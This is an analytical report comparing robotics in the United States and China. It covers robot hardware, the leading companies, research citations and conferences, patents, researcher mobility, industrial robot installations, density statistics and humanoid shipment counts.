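# Robotics competition between the United States and China, and what Western research can learn from Chinese labs

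## What counts as leading in robotics?

Robotics is the engineering of machines that move under program control to do physical work. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counts a machine as a robot if people can program its motion in two or more axes and it acts in its environment with some autonomy. That definition includes a welding arm and a walking humanoid but excludes drones, self-driving cars and voice assistants, as VerWey (2026) explains in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

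Whether China or the United States leads in robotics depends on the kind of robot and the part of the robot being compared. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, against almost 38,500 in the United States, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). But American companies remain ahead in some of the most advanced robot software.

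### The parts of a robot

A robot's body is a set of rigid links connected by joints. A factory arm usually has six or seven motors, stands on a heavy fixed base and runs on mains power. A humanoid has 20 to 30 motors or more in a light frame of aluminium alloy or carbon fibre, and carries its own battery.

An actuator drives each joint. Small electric motors work best at high speed with little turning force, but a joint needs to turn slowly with a lot of force, so most actuators pair the motor with a reducer, a set of precision gears. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute moves the joint at 30, and the turning force rises almost a hundredfold, minus friction losses. The gears must fit very tightly, because a tenth of a degree of play in a shoulder joint can put a hand one metre away nearly two millimetres out of place, which is enough to miss a screw hole.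 Such tolerances help explain why a few specialists, including Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, hold so much of the market for these parts.

Sensors supply the measurements. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, force sensors measure how hard the robot is pushing, an inertial unit detects tilt, and cameras or laser scanners capture the scene. Many factory arms have little beyond encoders, so they can repeat a movement exactly but will miss a workpiece that has shifted by a few centimetres.

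The onboard computer runs two kinds of software that news reports tend to treat as one. Control software turns a target position into motor commands. Many times a second, it compares each joint's angle, measured by an encoder, with the target angle and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference. On a legged robot, it must also keep the machine upright. The other kind of software determines which movements to make. In a conventional factory, an engineer chooses them beforehand, by writing a program or by guiding the arm through the task with a handheld controller and storing the positions.

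In the newer approach, a learned model makes that choice. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as a request to put a cup in the sink, and outputs the robot's next movements. Google DeepMind originated the approach with a model called RT-2, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. A backflip depends mainly on the robot's body and control software, but clearing the table in an unfamiliar kitchen also requires a good learned model, and nobody has yet made such a model reliable.

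### Industrial robots, quadrupeds and humanoids

Industrial robots are the mature product. According to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they pay for themselves where tasks repeat, the surroundings are predictable, volumes are large, precision matters and the buyer can afford the capital cost. Car and electronics plants meet these conditions best and buy the most robots in China. Clothing factories don't meet them, because robot arms handle boxes and car parts well but fail with soft, stretchy cloth. Warehouses rely on another established type, the wheeled mobile robot that carries goods across the floor.

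Quadrupeds are newer, though companies already sell them for practical work. Four legs keep a machine stable and let it climb stairs or cross rubble where wheels would get stuck. Industrial firms use them to inspect plants, and universities buy them to study walking. Most have no hands, so they carry sensors and do little manual work.

Humanoids are meant to do the widest range of jobs but have the least proven record. The argument for them is that people built factories, homes and tools to fit the human body, so one humanoid could do many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. But legs and hands need many more actuators, two-legged machines fall over, and a fixed arm or a wheeled base is usually cheaper for any single job. VerWey finds that the best performers are still robots whose hardware and software suit one specific task.

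IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy* rules out mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers or household machines in the near and medium term. IFR represents an industry that makes most of its money from conventional arms, which may bias its forecast, but people in the Chinese humanoid business describe much the same limits. UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are about half as efficient as a human worker, MERICS reports. "The robots' IQ is too low," the entrepreneur Tang Wenbin said in Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*.

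The humanoids in promotional videos seldom act on their own, MERICS warns. Either engineers have programmed the routine in advance or a person is controlling the machine remotely (teleoperation). Robots can already do some narrow jobs. The battery maker CATL says that robots from the start-up Spirit AI connect flexible cables during battery-pack tests with very few failures, according to *中国具身智能上半年融资935亿元，制造业优势成训练机器人AI大脑天然试验场* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). This is a real achievement because flexible cable is hard to handle, but it covers only one operation in one kind of plant.

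### Embodied AI

Much of the current excitement concerns embodied AI, AI that perceives and acts through a physical machine. Nvidia's preferred term, "physical AI", means much the same. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He, who hold that intelligent behaviour arises from the interaction between an agent and its environment. Embodied AI includes drones and self-driving cars, which the IFR leaves out of its robot counts, and in Chinese usage it can also include agents in simulated worlds. Figures for embodied AI investment and robot sales may therefore describe quite different industries.

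In China the term is also tied to an argument, made by a number of the country's leading AI scientists, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, will require physical experience. They argue that a system trained only on text and pictures learns from other people's descriptions of the world. A language model, for example, has only what people wrote about falling glasses, while a robot can knock a glass off a table and record what happens. Hannas and colleagues are sympathetic to this view and list further benefits, such as fewer fabricated answers and the whole world as a source of experience.

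They call these benefits theoretical, which seems right. Data from physical robots are scarce and slow to collect, and vision-language-action models get their ability to interpret instructions from the same language models that the theory's supporters consider insufficient. Still, whether or not the theory is true, it gives Chinese planners a reason other than factory output to fund robots.

### Five things a country can lead in

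At a conference in Beijing in August 2026, Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group Association for Advancing Automation, said that "China is ahead because it has a national strategy". Yiyi Zhang (2026) reported the remark in *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*, an article for the state-run newspaper Global Times that also mentioned Chinese manufacturing and the large-scale deployment of robots. These are good grounds for saying that China leads in making and using robots, but they don't show who does the best research, makes the critical parts or writes the best software.

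Leadership in research means publishing work that others build on. The number of papers is a weak guide to that, so analysts also look at citations. VerWey finds that China publishes more papers, but the United States gets more citations per paper.

Making components is a separate business with different leaders. Reducers, bearings, precision screws, sensors, batteries and chips go into robots of every brand, so a company that dominates one of these components has influence over all the robot makers that use it. Most of these suppliers sell mainly to car, aerospace or electronics firms, and VerWey expects them to put those larger customers first when they can't fill every order.

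When most people hear that a country leads in robotics, they picture it making complete robots. Even by that measure, the leader depends on the product. Non-Chinese makers such as ABB and Fanuc still dominate the high end of the market for industrial arms, while Chinese firms lead in the low and middle range and build most of the world's humanoids.

A country can also lead in using robots, measured either by the number of machines or by the number relative to its workforce. China installs by far the most, but South Korea, Singapore and Germany have the most industrial robots per manufacturing worker, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Sales don't measure use either, since humanoids that have left the factory are not necessarily at work, as China's state news agency, Xinhua, points out in its Korean-language article *中 체화지능, '몸체' 경쟁에서 '두뇌' 경쟁으로 전환 가속...상용화 과제는?* (2026).

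The last kind of leadership is in software that would let robots do new jobs in new places without a new program for each. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has defined success as a robot completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, given only a spoken instruction. He thinks the industry may be getting close. In Phoenix's account of the Reuters reporting, American companies keep a lead in some advanced systems, while Chinese developers have easier access to robot makers and factories where they can test their own. Chinese companies are now investing heavily in this software, according to Reuters' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026).

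China leads in making humanoid robots but trails in the software tools and in some of the most precise parts. The Chinese company Unitree can sell its robots for less than half the price of foreign rivals, largely because China's electric-car industry already makes many of the parts. But Unitree uses Nvidia's simulation software to train its robots in complex movements, and it was among the first buyers of Nvidia's latest onboard robot computer. Chinese robotics firms also depend heavily on Schaeffler of Germany and on THK and NSK of Japan for the most precise ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into exact straight-line motion.

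The American position is closer to the reverse. MERICS cites a Chinese industry ranking that gives the United States an A for computing and data processing but a C for key mechanical components and sensors, where Japan gets the A and China a B. Letter grades are crude, but these fit VerWey's more detailed survey, which finds that no country has a complete robotics supply chain of its own.

### The main companies

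Three Chinese firms matter most here. Wang founded Unitree in 2016 after working briefly at the drone maker DJI (*China tech war expands to humanoid robots*, 2026). The company, based in Hangzhou, now sells low-priced quadrupeds and humanoids. AgiBot, in Shanghai, makes humanoids, develops its own AI models and runs sites where robots carry out tasks to generate training data. UBTech, in Shenzhen, is testing its Walker humanoids in electric-car factories.

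In the United States, Boston Dynamics builds the Atlas humanoid and the Spot quadruped. Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus. Figure builds both humanoids and Helix, the model that runs them. The start-up Physical Intelligence focuses on models for robots. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of the American company Alphabet, develops the Gemini Robotics models. Nvidia sells chips for training such models and small computers for running them inside robots. It also supplies simulation software and openly available models.

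The established makers of industrial arms are European and Japanese. The industry's "Big Four" are ABB, a Swiss-Swedish group; KUKA, a German company now owned by the Chinese appliance maker Midea; and Japan's Fanuc and Yaskawa.

A robot maker's nationality depends partly on how analysts classify it. KUKA has its headquarters in Germany but is Chinese-owned, so its arms could be credited to either country. The same difficulty arises with Boston Dynamics, which operates in the United States but belongs to Hyundai of South Korea, and with Nabtesco, which makes Japanese-designed reducers in China for Chinese customers.

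### Why governments and laboratories take part

The most common reason governments give for wanting robots is a shortage of labour. China's population is ageing and its industrial workforce is shrinking, as Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura note in Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026). Employers in the United States also expect shortages in manufacturing, logistics and health care. MERICS doubts that robots are as good a solution as Chinese policy documents suggest, because China has high youth unemployment and nearly 300 million migrant workers, many of them in insecure jobs that could be automated.

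Industrial rivalry is a second motive. Beijing wants to keep whole production chains inside China, and humanoids are an unusually open field. The consultant Georg Stieler observes in Swissnex's *The Shape of Things to Come* that foreign companies don't have a lead of several decades in humanoids, and compares the situation to that of electric cars. European governments have already faced Chinese competition in electric cars. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany visited Unitree in early 2026, days after its robots performed martial arts on Chinese national television. Marina Zhang (2026), writing in The Diplomat, took the visit as evidence that the show was an industrial signal and not just a stunt.

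The American and Chinese armed forces have also pursued robots for decades, and many of the technologies have both civilian and military uses. Footage that appeared in late 2026 showed a robot from Norinco, a state-backed Chinese arms maker, crawling under barbed wire and dropping a mock explosive charge. Outside observers could not tell whether it was acting autonomously. Both governments have cited national security in restricting trade in robots.

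Research laboratories belong in this contest because the hardest part of building a humanoid robot, making it useful, is still a research problem. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of AgiBot, told Xinhua that robot companies without their own large AI models have no future. Some of the candidate methods come from company laboratories such as Google DeepMind, and others come from universities. Stanford researchers, for example, helped create OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model.

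Laboratories also buy robots. The humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 were used mainly for data collection and research, according to Counterpoint Research figures in OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*. A university group that buys a research platform, a ready-made robot it can program, saves the months or years it would take to design one. The robot's price, the speed of repairs and how much access the maker gives to the control software all affect how many experiments the group can run.

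## Who does the most influential robotics research?

A paper with many citations has at least caught other researchers' attention. China now has more highly cited robotics papers than the United States, although American papers receive more citations on average.

### Articles and citations

The fullest recent count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Georgetown center that published VerWey's primer. ETO counted 64,020 English-language robotics articles from China between 2019 and 2024, or 26% of the world total, and 37,957 from the United States, or 15%. Chinese output grew by 86% over the period and American output by 14%. But American articles averaged 21.4 citations, against 14.7 for Chinese ones.

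A separate ranking covers highly cited articles, which ETO's *Documentation* defines as the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations. Of the roughly 24,500 robotics articles in this group, China has 8,390 and the United States has 6,068.

| 2019–2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 64,020 | 37,957 |
| Total citations (articles × average) | about 941,000 | about 812,000 |
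| Highly cited articles | 8,390 | 6,068 |
| Citations per article | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| Share of articles that are highly cited | 13% | 16% |
| Citations per highly cited article | 69.1 | 89.9 |

China leads the United States on every total but trails it on every average. This can happen because a weak paper adds to a total but lowers an average. If a laboratory with ten papers cited 30 times each publishes ten more that are cited 5 times each, its total citations rise from 300 to 350 and its average falls from 30 to 17.5, even though its best work is as good as before.

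China has over 2,300 more highly cited articles than the United States, so the averages are no evidence that it lacks excellent research. The averages matter more to a reader who picks up an unfamiliar paper. An American article has about a one in six chance of being highly cited, and a Chinese article about one in eight. Both rates are above the world average, which is one in ten by definition.

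The age of the articles explains a little of the gap. Older articles have had longer to collect citations, and more of China's articles are recent because its output has grown so fast. If output rose in equal yearly steps and articles gained citations at a constant rate, this age difference would give the average American article about 10% more citations than the average Chinese one, but the actual difference is 46%. ETO selects highly cited articles separately for each year, which removes most of the effect of age, and an American article is still 22% more likely to be selected.

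Some smaller countries have higher citation averages than the United States or China. British articles average 23 citations, and 19% of them are highly cited. Switzerland's highly cited articles average 101.4 citations. The United States has high averages and a larger output, with three times as many highly cited articles as Britain.

### Problems with the counts

ETO counts an article once for each country where at least one of its authors works. A paper with nine authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at Stanford adds one to both the Chinese and American totals. Other analysts would split it, giving China 0.9 and the United States 0.1. Papers by international teams tend to be cited more, so ETO's method probably raises both countries' share of highly cited work.

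Researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, whose work they hear about first. This raises citation counts for countries with large research communities, and China's is now the largest. ETO's figures don't separate domestic citations from foreign ones, so they can't show how much Chinese robotics influences research elsewhere.

The table understates China's lead in volume because ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract, and Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to obtain data on Chinese-language publications. ETO also cannot count research that companies and armed forces do not publish.

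University hiring and promotion rules that reward the number of publications also give researchers a reason to spread one result over several papers. Robotics as a whole has more papers than important results. The Robotics and Automation Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a worldwide professional body, runs many of the field's conferences and journals. The society's *Surviving the Paper Deluge* (2026) describes an assessment of more than 300 papers, of which only about 20% made highly notable contributions. The rest offered incremental improvements or new applications. The assessors also tried using language models for the job, but the models could not recognise papers that overstated their results or returned to problems others had already solved, and citation counts can't identify such papers either.

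Japan best shows why citations shouldn't be treated as a measure of engineering skill. Its articles average 7.5 citations, and fewer than 5% are highly cited. Yet Japan is home to Fanuc, Yaskawa and Harmonic Drive Systems, and much of what such companies know about making motors and gears never appears in a journal.

*How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, cites an older count by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) that also puts China ahead in highly cited research. China had 27.9% of the most-cited robotics research and the United States 24.6%. In that count, the United States had published slightly more papers overall, and a larger share of the Chinese papers was highly cited. ETO finds the reverse on both points, most likely because ASPI and ETO define robotics differently. ETO assigns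 articles to subjects with statistical models and calls its totals estimates.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Using ETO's figures for 2018–2023, VerWey reported about 10 citations per Chinese article and 19 per American one. Moving the period forward by one year cut the American advantage from about 90% to 46%. Some of this may be because China is catching up. But China's share of all articles also fell, from 28% to 26%, even though its output was growing much faster than that of most large producers. A change in the database explains that decline better than a change in research does.

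### Universities and companies

Eight of the ten institutions with the most robotics articles are Chinese, and none is American. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state network of research institutes, comes first with 3,417. Harbin Institute of Technology and Tsinghua follow. The list slightly overstates China's share because it counts the academy's own university separately.

The academy again leads in highly cited articles with 664, ahead of Tsinghua with 594 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 495. ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon University are also in the top ten, and the other five are Chinese universities.

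Chinese universities differ widely in how often their robotics articles are highly cited. About 27% of Tsinghua's are, compared with 15% of Harbin's and an American average of 16%. The gap between Tsinghua and Harbin is about four times the gap between the American and Chinese averages. MIT is still ahead of Tsinghua. It published too few articles to make the top ten by volume, which means that at least 32% of its articles are highly cited, and those average 123.9 citations, compared with 80.1 for Tsinghua's highly cited articles. A Western group choosing a Chinese partner or deciding whose papers to follow would do better to compare individual universities than to rely on the national average.

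Companies publish far less. Honda has the most articles, 288, averaging 18.5 citations each. An American company, evidently Google, is second with 271 articles averaging 113.1 citations. Nvidia has 249 articles averaging 75.7. The highest-ranked Chinese technology company, Tencent, has 160 articles averaging 30.7. Three Chinese state-owned defence groups, including Norinco, are also in the top ten, with averages between 8.6 and 12.5.

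VerWey found no Chinese company in the top ten in the 2018–2023 figures, but the newer list has five. ETO has probably changed how it identifies companies, because state-owned groups can't have started publishing on that scale in one year. The new entries are therefore not evidence of a surge in Chinese corporate research. But the high citation averages of Google and Nvidia fit other evidence that American companies are strong in robot software.

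The list includes no specialist robot makers because they publish too little. Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech, Boston Dynamics, ABB, KUKA, Fanuc and Yaskawa are all absent. Article counts are therefore almost useless for judging the engineering inside these companies, including the ones whose machines other researchers buy.

### Robotics conferences

Robotics researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers select full papers. The two largest are the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) and the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS), which cover the whole field. The smaller Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) focuses on robots that learn from data. Conference papers give an earlier view of a country's research than citations, which take years to build up.

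The website Paper Copilot compiles how often each country appears in the affiliations of conference authors. The figures below come from its venue overviews for ICRA 2020, ICRA 2024, IROS 2024 and CORL 2025.

| Conference | United States | China | Chinese listings per 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRA 2020 | 1,632 | 564 | 35 |
| ICRA 2024 | 2,741 | 2,438 | 89 |
| IROS 2024 | 1,576 | 2,024 | 128 |
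| CoRL 2025 | 916 | 334 | 36 |

These numbers seem to count authors rather than papers, since CoRL accepted only 263 papers in 2025. Large teams therefore add more to the count than small ones. Among ICRA's 2026 best-paper finalists, a paper on Dexora, an open vision-language-action model for two-handed robots, has 25 authors, and one on spherical rolling robots has two.

Even so, the change at ICRA is too large for team size alone to explain. Chinese listings more than quadrupled in four years and caught up with American listings, which grew by about two thirds. At IROS, China was already ahead in 2024.

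At CoRL, by contrast, seven of the eight most frequent affiliations in 2025 were American. Stanford led with 122, and Tsinghua came fifth with 62. The conference's most common topics are imitation learning, in which a robot learns from recorded examples of a task, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. Both are central to the learned models that would let robots do unfamiliar jobs. CoRL is one small conference, but the American lead there is in the area where American companies are also strongest.

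The general conferences have kept growing. ICRA accepted 1,606 papers in 2025. In 2026 it accepted 1,882 of 4,947 submissions from 86 countries, according to *Paper Explorer*, a searchable index of that year's programme.

In October 2025, IROS was held in Hangzhou, Unitree's home city, its first time in mainland China since 2006. Han, Guo and Wang (2026) report in *Advancing the Human–Robot Frontiers Through Global Collaboration* that it drew a record 8,004 registered participants, more than half of them students. Chinese scholars and companies presented nearly 1,000 papers there, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University Global College, whose dean chaired the event. The college does not give the total number of papers, and conferences draw more people from the host country. At ICRA 2025 in Atlanta, the United States had the most participants and China the second most, according to ICRA.

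General machine-learning conferences are less informative about robotics because most of their papers are not about robots, but they show a similar pattern. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions accounted for about 40% of author affiliations on ordinary poster papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and 30% on the 4% of papers that reviewers chose for talks. American institutions accounted for roughly 30% and 40%, respectively. Ling's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reports another analysis of the conference, limited to the 50 institutions that contributed most, in which mainland China had about 44% and the United States about 32%.

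Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* that reinforcement learning and robotics had become the largest and fastest-growing field at NeurIPS, another leading conference, where China was the biggest contributor. Some Chinese work on robot learning may therefore appear there instead of at CoRL, which would make the American lead in robot learning look larger than it is.

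### Prizes

Prizes are judged by experts who have read the work, which is an advantage over citation counts, but many reward research that is decades old. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *2026 IEEE RAS Awards Ceremony* (2026) lists the winners of the society's main career awards. Roland Siegwart of ETH Zurich won the top award, for robot design and navigation. John Leonard of MIT won the pioneer award, and Henrik Christensen of the University of California San Diego won the leadership award. None of the three is at a Chinese institution, partly because few Chinese researchers were prominent in the field when these careers began. In 2019, however, the top award went to Zexiang Li and Frank Wang, the professor and former student behind the drone maker DJI.

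The society's early-career awards are a better guide to the present. Of the five winners in 2026, three work in the United States, one in Switzerland, one in Germany and, again, none in China. But five people are a small sample, and candidates well known to the society's American and European members may have an advantage.

Chinese researchers appear to do better in awards for individual papers. FAST-LIVO2, by Chunran Zheng and colleagues from the University of Hong Kong, won the society's prize for the best article in its journal *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*. The system locates a robot using a laser scanner, a motion sensor and a camera. The product award went to a mobile-robot controller from SEER Robotics Europe, the European arm of a Shanghai company.

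ICRA's 2025 award for robot learning went to Kaiyuan Chen, Ken Goldberg and colleagues, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, for software that manages large sets of robot data. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot was among the finalists (Robohub, *Congratulations to the #ICRA2025 best paper award winners*, 2025).

News reports on such prizes can confuse ancestry with nationality. PulseAugur's *Chinese scholars win top awards at ICRA 2026 robotics conference* is a machine-written English summary of a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, whose headline used *huaren*, a word for people of Chinese descent anywhere. Of the three researchers named, Hu Ruizhen works at Shenzhen University, but Shi Guanya is at Carnegie Mellon and Wang Xiaolong is at the University of California San Diego and Meta. A count by affiliation would credit Hu's work to China and the other two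 researchers' work to the United States.

Best-paper committees also have to guess which work will stay influential. One ICRA award instead goes to the most influential paper from roughly two decades earlier. The 2026 winner was a 2008 paper by Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha on how moving robots can avoid each other without central control. China's share of the field was much smaller in 2008 than it is now, so the award can't yet show how influential the country's recent surge of papers will be.

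### Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but only in the country that grants it, so an inventor who wants protection in several countries has to apply in each. Analysts often group these applications into a patent family and count the family once. This avoids counting one invention many times, but it also gives an invention patented only at home the same weight as one its owner thought worth protecting in ten countries.

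Such choices can change which country leads. ITIF reports that China accounted for 35% of the world's robotics patents between 2005 and 2019 and the United States for about 13%. But VerWey cites a Bank of America analysis of the technology industry's robotics filings in the last quarter of 2023, in which the United States had 34% and China 24%. The longer series deserves more trust as a measure of quantity, because the Bank of America analysis covers only one quarter and one industry.

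However, the number of patents is weak evidence of their quality. Universities filed 92% of China's robotics patents in the 2005–2019 data but 8% of those in the United States, where companies filed 82%. Companies generally pay for patents because they hope to sell the inventions or keep rivals from using them. University researchers may also file to meet a funder's target or improve their record. Most Chinese robotics patents had no foreign counterpart, so their owners either saw little value in protection abroad or couldn't afford it.

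The Georgetown study behind these figures concluded that patents granted to China's strongest large filers do reflect significant research. Among humanoid makers, UBTech has 609 active patents and Boston Dynamics has 455, according to the data company PitchBook. These counts indicate that both companies do a good deal of development work, but not whether UBTech's Walker or Boston Dynamics' Atlas is the better robot.

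### Where robotics researchers train and work

All the national totals above credit a paper to the country where its authors work, regardless of where they grew up or studied. A researcher trained in both countries, such as a Tsinghua graduate who takes a doctorate at MIT and then returns to Beijing, adds papers to the American total while at MIT and to the Chinese total afterwards.

ASPI tries to separate these stages by recording the countries of first degree, postgraduate study and latest employer for each author of a highly cited paper on advanced robotics published between 2020 and 2024. Comparing the three can distinguish countries that educate many good researchers from those that attract them later. American universities have long done well by attracting researchers from abroad, so their output is sensitive to changes in immigration.

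Of the IEEE society's three early-career winners who work in the United States, Chuchu Fan of MIT took a first degree at Tsinghua, and Somil Bansal of Stanford studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. Both came to the United States for their doctorates and stayed. Another winner, Robert Katzschmann, earned a doctorate at MIT before moving to ETH Zurich. Three careers can't establish a rate, but they illustrate how much American robotics can benefit from undergraduate teaching abroad, and how a foreign laboratory can benefit from American training.

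Some commentators go further and count all researchers of Chinese origin as part of China's strength, which is a poor way to compare countries. A professor in Pittsburgh trains students there, spends American grants and often helps to found American companies, wherever the professor was born. In Ling's article, for example, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur adds Hong Kong, Singapore and Chinese-American researchers to mainland China's share of AI papers, partly as a joke.

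Researchers at Chinese and American universities also organised IROS in Hangzhou together. Hesheng Wang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University was general chair, and Yi Guo of Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey chaired the programme. The two later wrote up the conference with Lijun Han. Such contacts let each side learn of results and methods before publication, but they depend on people being able to travel.

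Both governments have recently changed visa policies that affect where researchers can work. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications to bring in skilled workers from abroad on the H-1B visa, which both universities and companies use. The fee makes it harder for American laboratories to hire roboticists directly from China or India. The next month China opened its K visa to young foreign graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. This removes one obstacle to moving to China, but whether many researchers go will also depend on language, pay and the prospect of permanent residence. ETO's figures end in 2024, before either change, so they don't show the effects. Any shift would appear first in where new doctoral graduates take jobs, and some years later in citations.

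## How large is China's lead in making and using robots?

China's lead over the United States is far larger in factories than in research journals. Chinese plants installed more than nine times as many industrial robots as American plants did in 2025, and Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids. But China has fewer robots per factory worker than the United States, and its humanoid makers depend on foreign suppliers for their most precise screws and their onboard computers.

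### Industrial robots

China installed 295,000 new industrial robots in 2024, a widely quoted figure from IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), which put China's share of the world total at 54% and its stock of robots in use at 2,027,000. Installations rose by 59,000 in 2025, to 354,000, an increase larger than the whole American market.

The final figures for 2025 put China's lead at 9.2 to one. IFR publishes some countries' results before others, and its June 2026 release gave a preliminary American figure for 2025, 38,000, alongside the Chinese figure for 2024. Treating both as 2025 figures gives a lead of less than eight to one.

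The table combines IFR's installations for 2025 with its latest robot densities, which are for 2024.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | In use per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |

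China probably had between 2.2 and 2.4 million factory robots at the end of 2025. Either figure is close to half of the world's five million. Factories worldwide installed 603,000 robots that year, but the number in use grew by only about 410,000, so owners must have retired roughly 190,000. The lower estimate assumes that all the retired robots were in China, and the higher one assumes that none were.

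The gap with the United States varies greatly between industries. Chinese car makers installed 78,900 robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is nearly six times the preliminary figure of 13,500 for American car plants. In electronics, China installed 96,400 robots, about thirty times the roughly 3,000 installed in the United States. China assembles a large share of the world's phones and computers, while the United States has few such plants to automate. Much of China's lead in installations therefore reflects what it manufactures rather than a greater willingness to automate the same work.

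Chinese brands sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%, down from 57% the year before. Foreign suppliers' sales there grew faster, by 27%, according to Popa (2026) in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. Foreign suppliers sold about 159,000 robots in China, four times as many as American factories bought from all suppliers. Demand from car makers explains part of the foreign suppliers' faster growth. In 2024 Chinese brands supplied 90% of the robots for China's metal and machinery plants and 59% of those for electronics, but only 31% of those for car plants, and car makers' orders then rose by 38%.

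Sales of Chinese robots also fell in industries that had only just begun to use them. The IFR reported rapid growth for 2024 in food processing and clothing, where Chinese firms supplied 80% and 100% of the robots. The next year, installations fell by 37% in the food industry and by 92% in textiles, from 5,700 to fewer than 500, so one year of rapid growth in a new industry is poor evidence that robots have become economical there.

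Chinese production statistics are much higher than IFR's. MERICS compares China's 2025 output of humanoids with an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots. The industrial robot figure comes from an August 2025 newspaper article, so it can't cover all of 2025. It is also slightly higher than IFR's count for the entire world in 2024. Chinese statisticians are probably including machines that IFR leaves out, so the two series shouldn't be compared.

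IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, when it forecasts 806,000 robot installations worldwide. If both forecasts are right, China's share in 2029 will be between 53% and 64%. IFR may overstate growth, but China would keep its lead even if its market stayed at 354,000 robots a year, which would be 44% of the forecast world total.

### Robots per worker

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China at 470 in 2023, third in the world, and the United States at 295. But IFR's figures for 2024, published in April 2026, put China at 166, 22nd in the world, and the United States at 307.

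China had not scrapped two thirds of its robots. The number of workers in the calculation had changed, and dividing the stock by the density shows by how much:

- 2023: 1,760,000 robots ÷ 470 × 10,000 = about 37 million workers
- 2024: 2,027,000 robots ÷ 166 × 10,000 = about 122 million workers

IFR says it revised its figure because China's National Bureau of Statistics had issued updated labour data. Takayuki Ito, IFR's president at the time of the earlier figure, described the country's manufacturing workforce as "around 37 million people" in a Business Wire release. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, had found the likely source of that number before IFR changed it. The Chinese statistical yearbook lists 35.8 million manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category from the planned economy that leaves out private companies. The bureau's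 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people.

The blogger calculated a density of 167 for 2023, almost the same as IFR's new figure of 166, but the match is partly a coincidence. IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had 15% more robots, and it implies a workforce close to the census total, which includes the self-employed. IFR's American figure of 307 implies 12.9 million workers, which matches a survey that counts only employees on company payrolls. Leaving the self-employed out of the Chinese figure too would make the comparison fairer and raise China's density to about 193, still well below the American figure.

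The revision changed IFR's world average density as well as China's rank. The average fell from 162 in 2023 to 132 in 2024, although the number of robots in use was rising. Many reports still repeat claims, based on the old figures, that China has overtaken the United States, Germany and Japan in density.

Relative to their manufacturing workforces, China and the United States are adding robots at about the same pace. In 2025 China installed 29 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, or 34 if the self-employed are excluded, and the United States installed about 30. To match the American density of 307 robots per 10,000 workers, China would need about 3.7 million robots in use. Reaching that total would take roughly four more years at the 2025 installation rate, not counting replacements for robots that wear out.

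The total number of robots matters to robot makers because it determines how many machines they can sell and how cheaply they can make them. Density is the better measure of how automated a typical factory is, and it is highest in smaller countries with large car or electronics industries, above all South Korea.

### Counting humanoids

Counts of humanoid robots are much less certain. For 2025, MERICS reports that China produced 12,800, about 90% of the world total, which implies about 14,200 worldwide. Counterpoint Research counted roughly 16,000 installed, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands*. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 18,000 shipped, according to Tarre (2026), *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*.

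Timing explains some of the difference. MERICS took its number from press reports published in early January 2026. On 22 January, Unitree announced that it had shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, well above the estimates of several research firms, including Omdia's 4,200.

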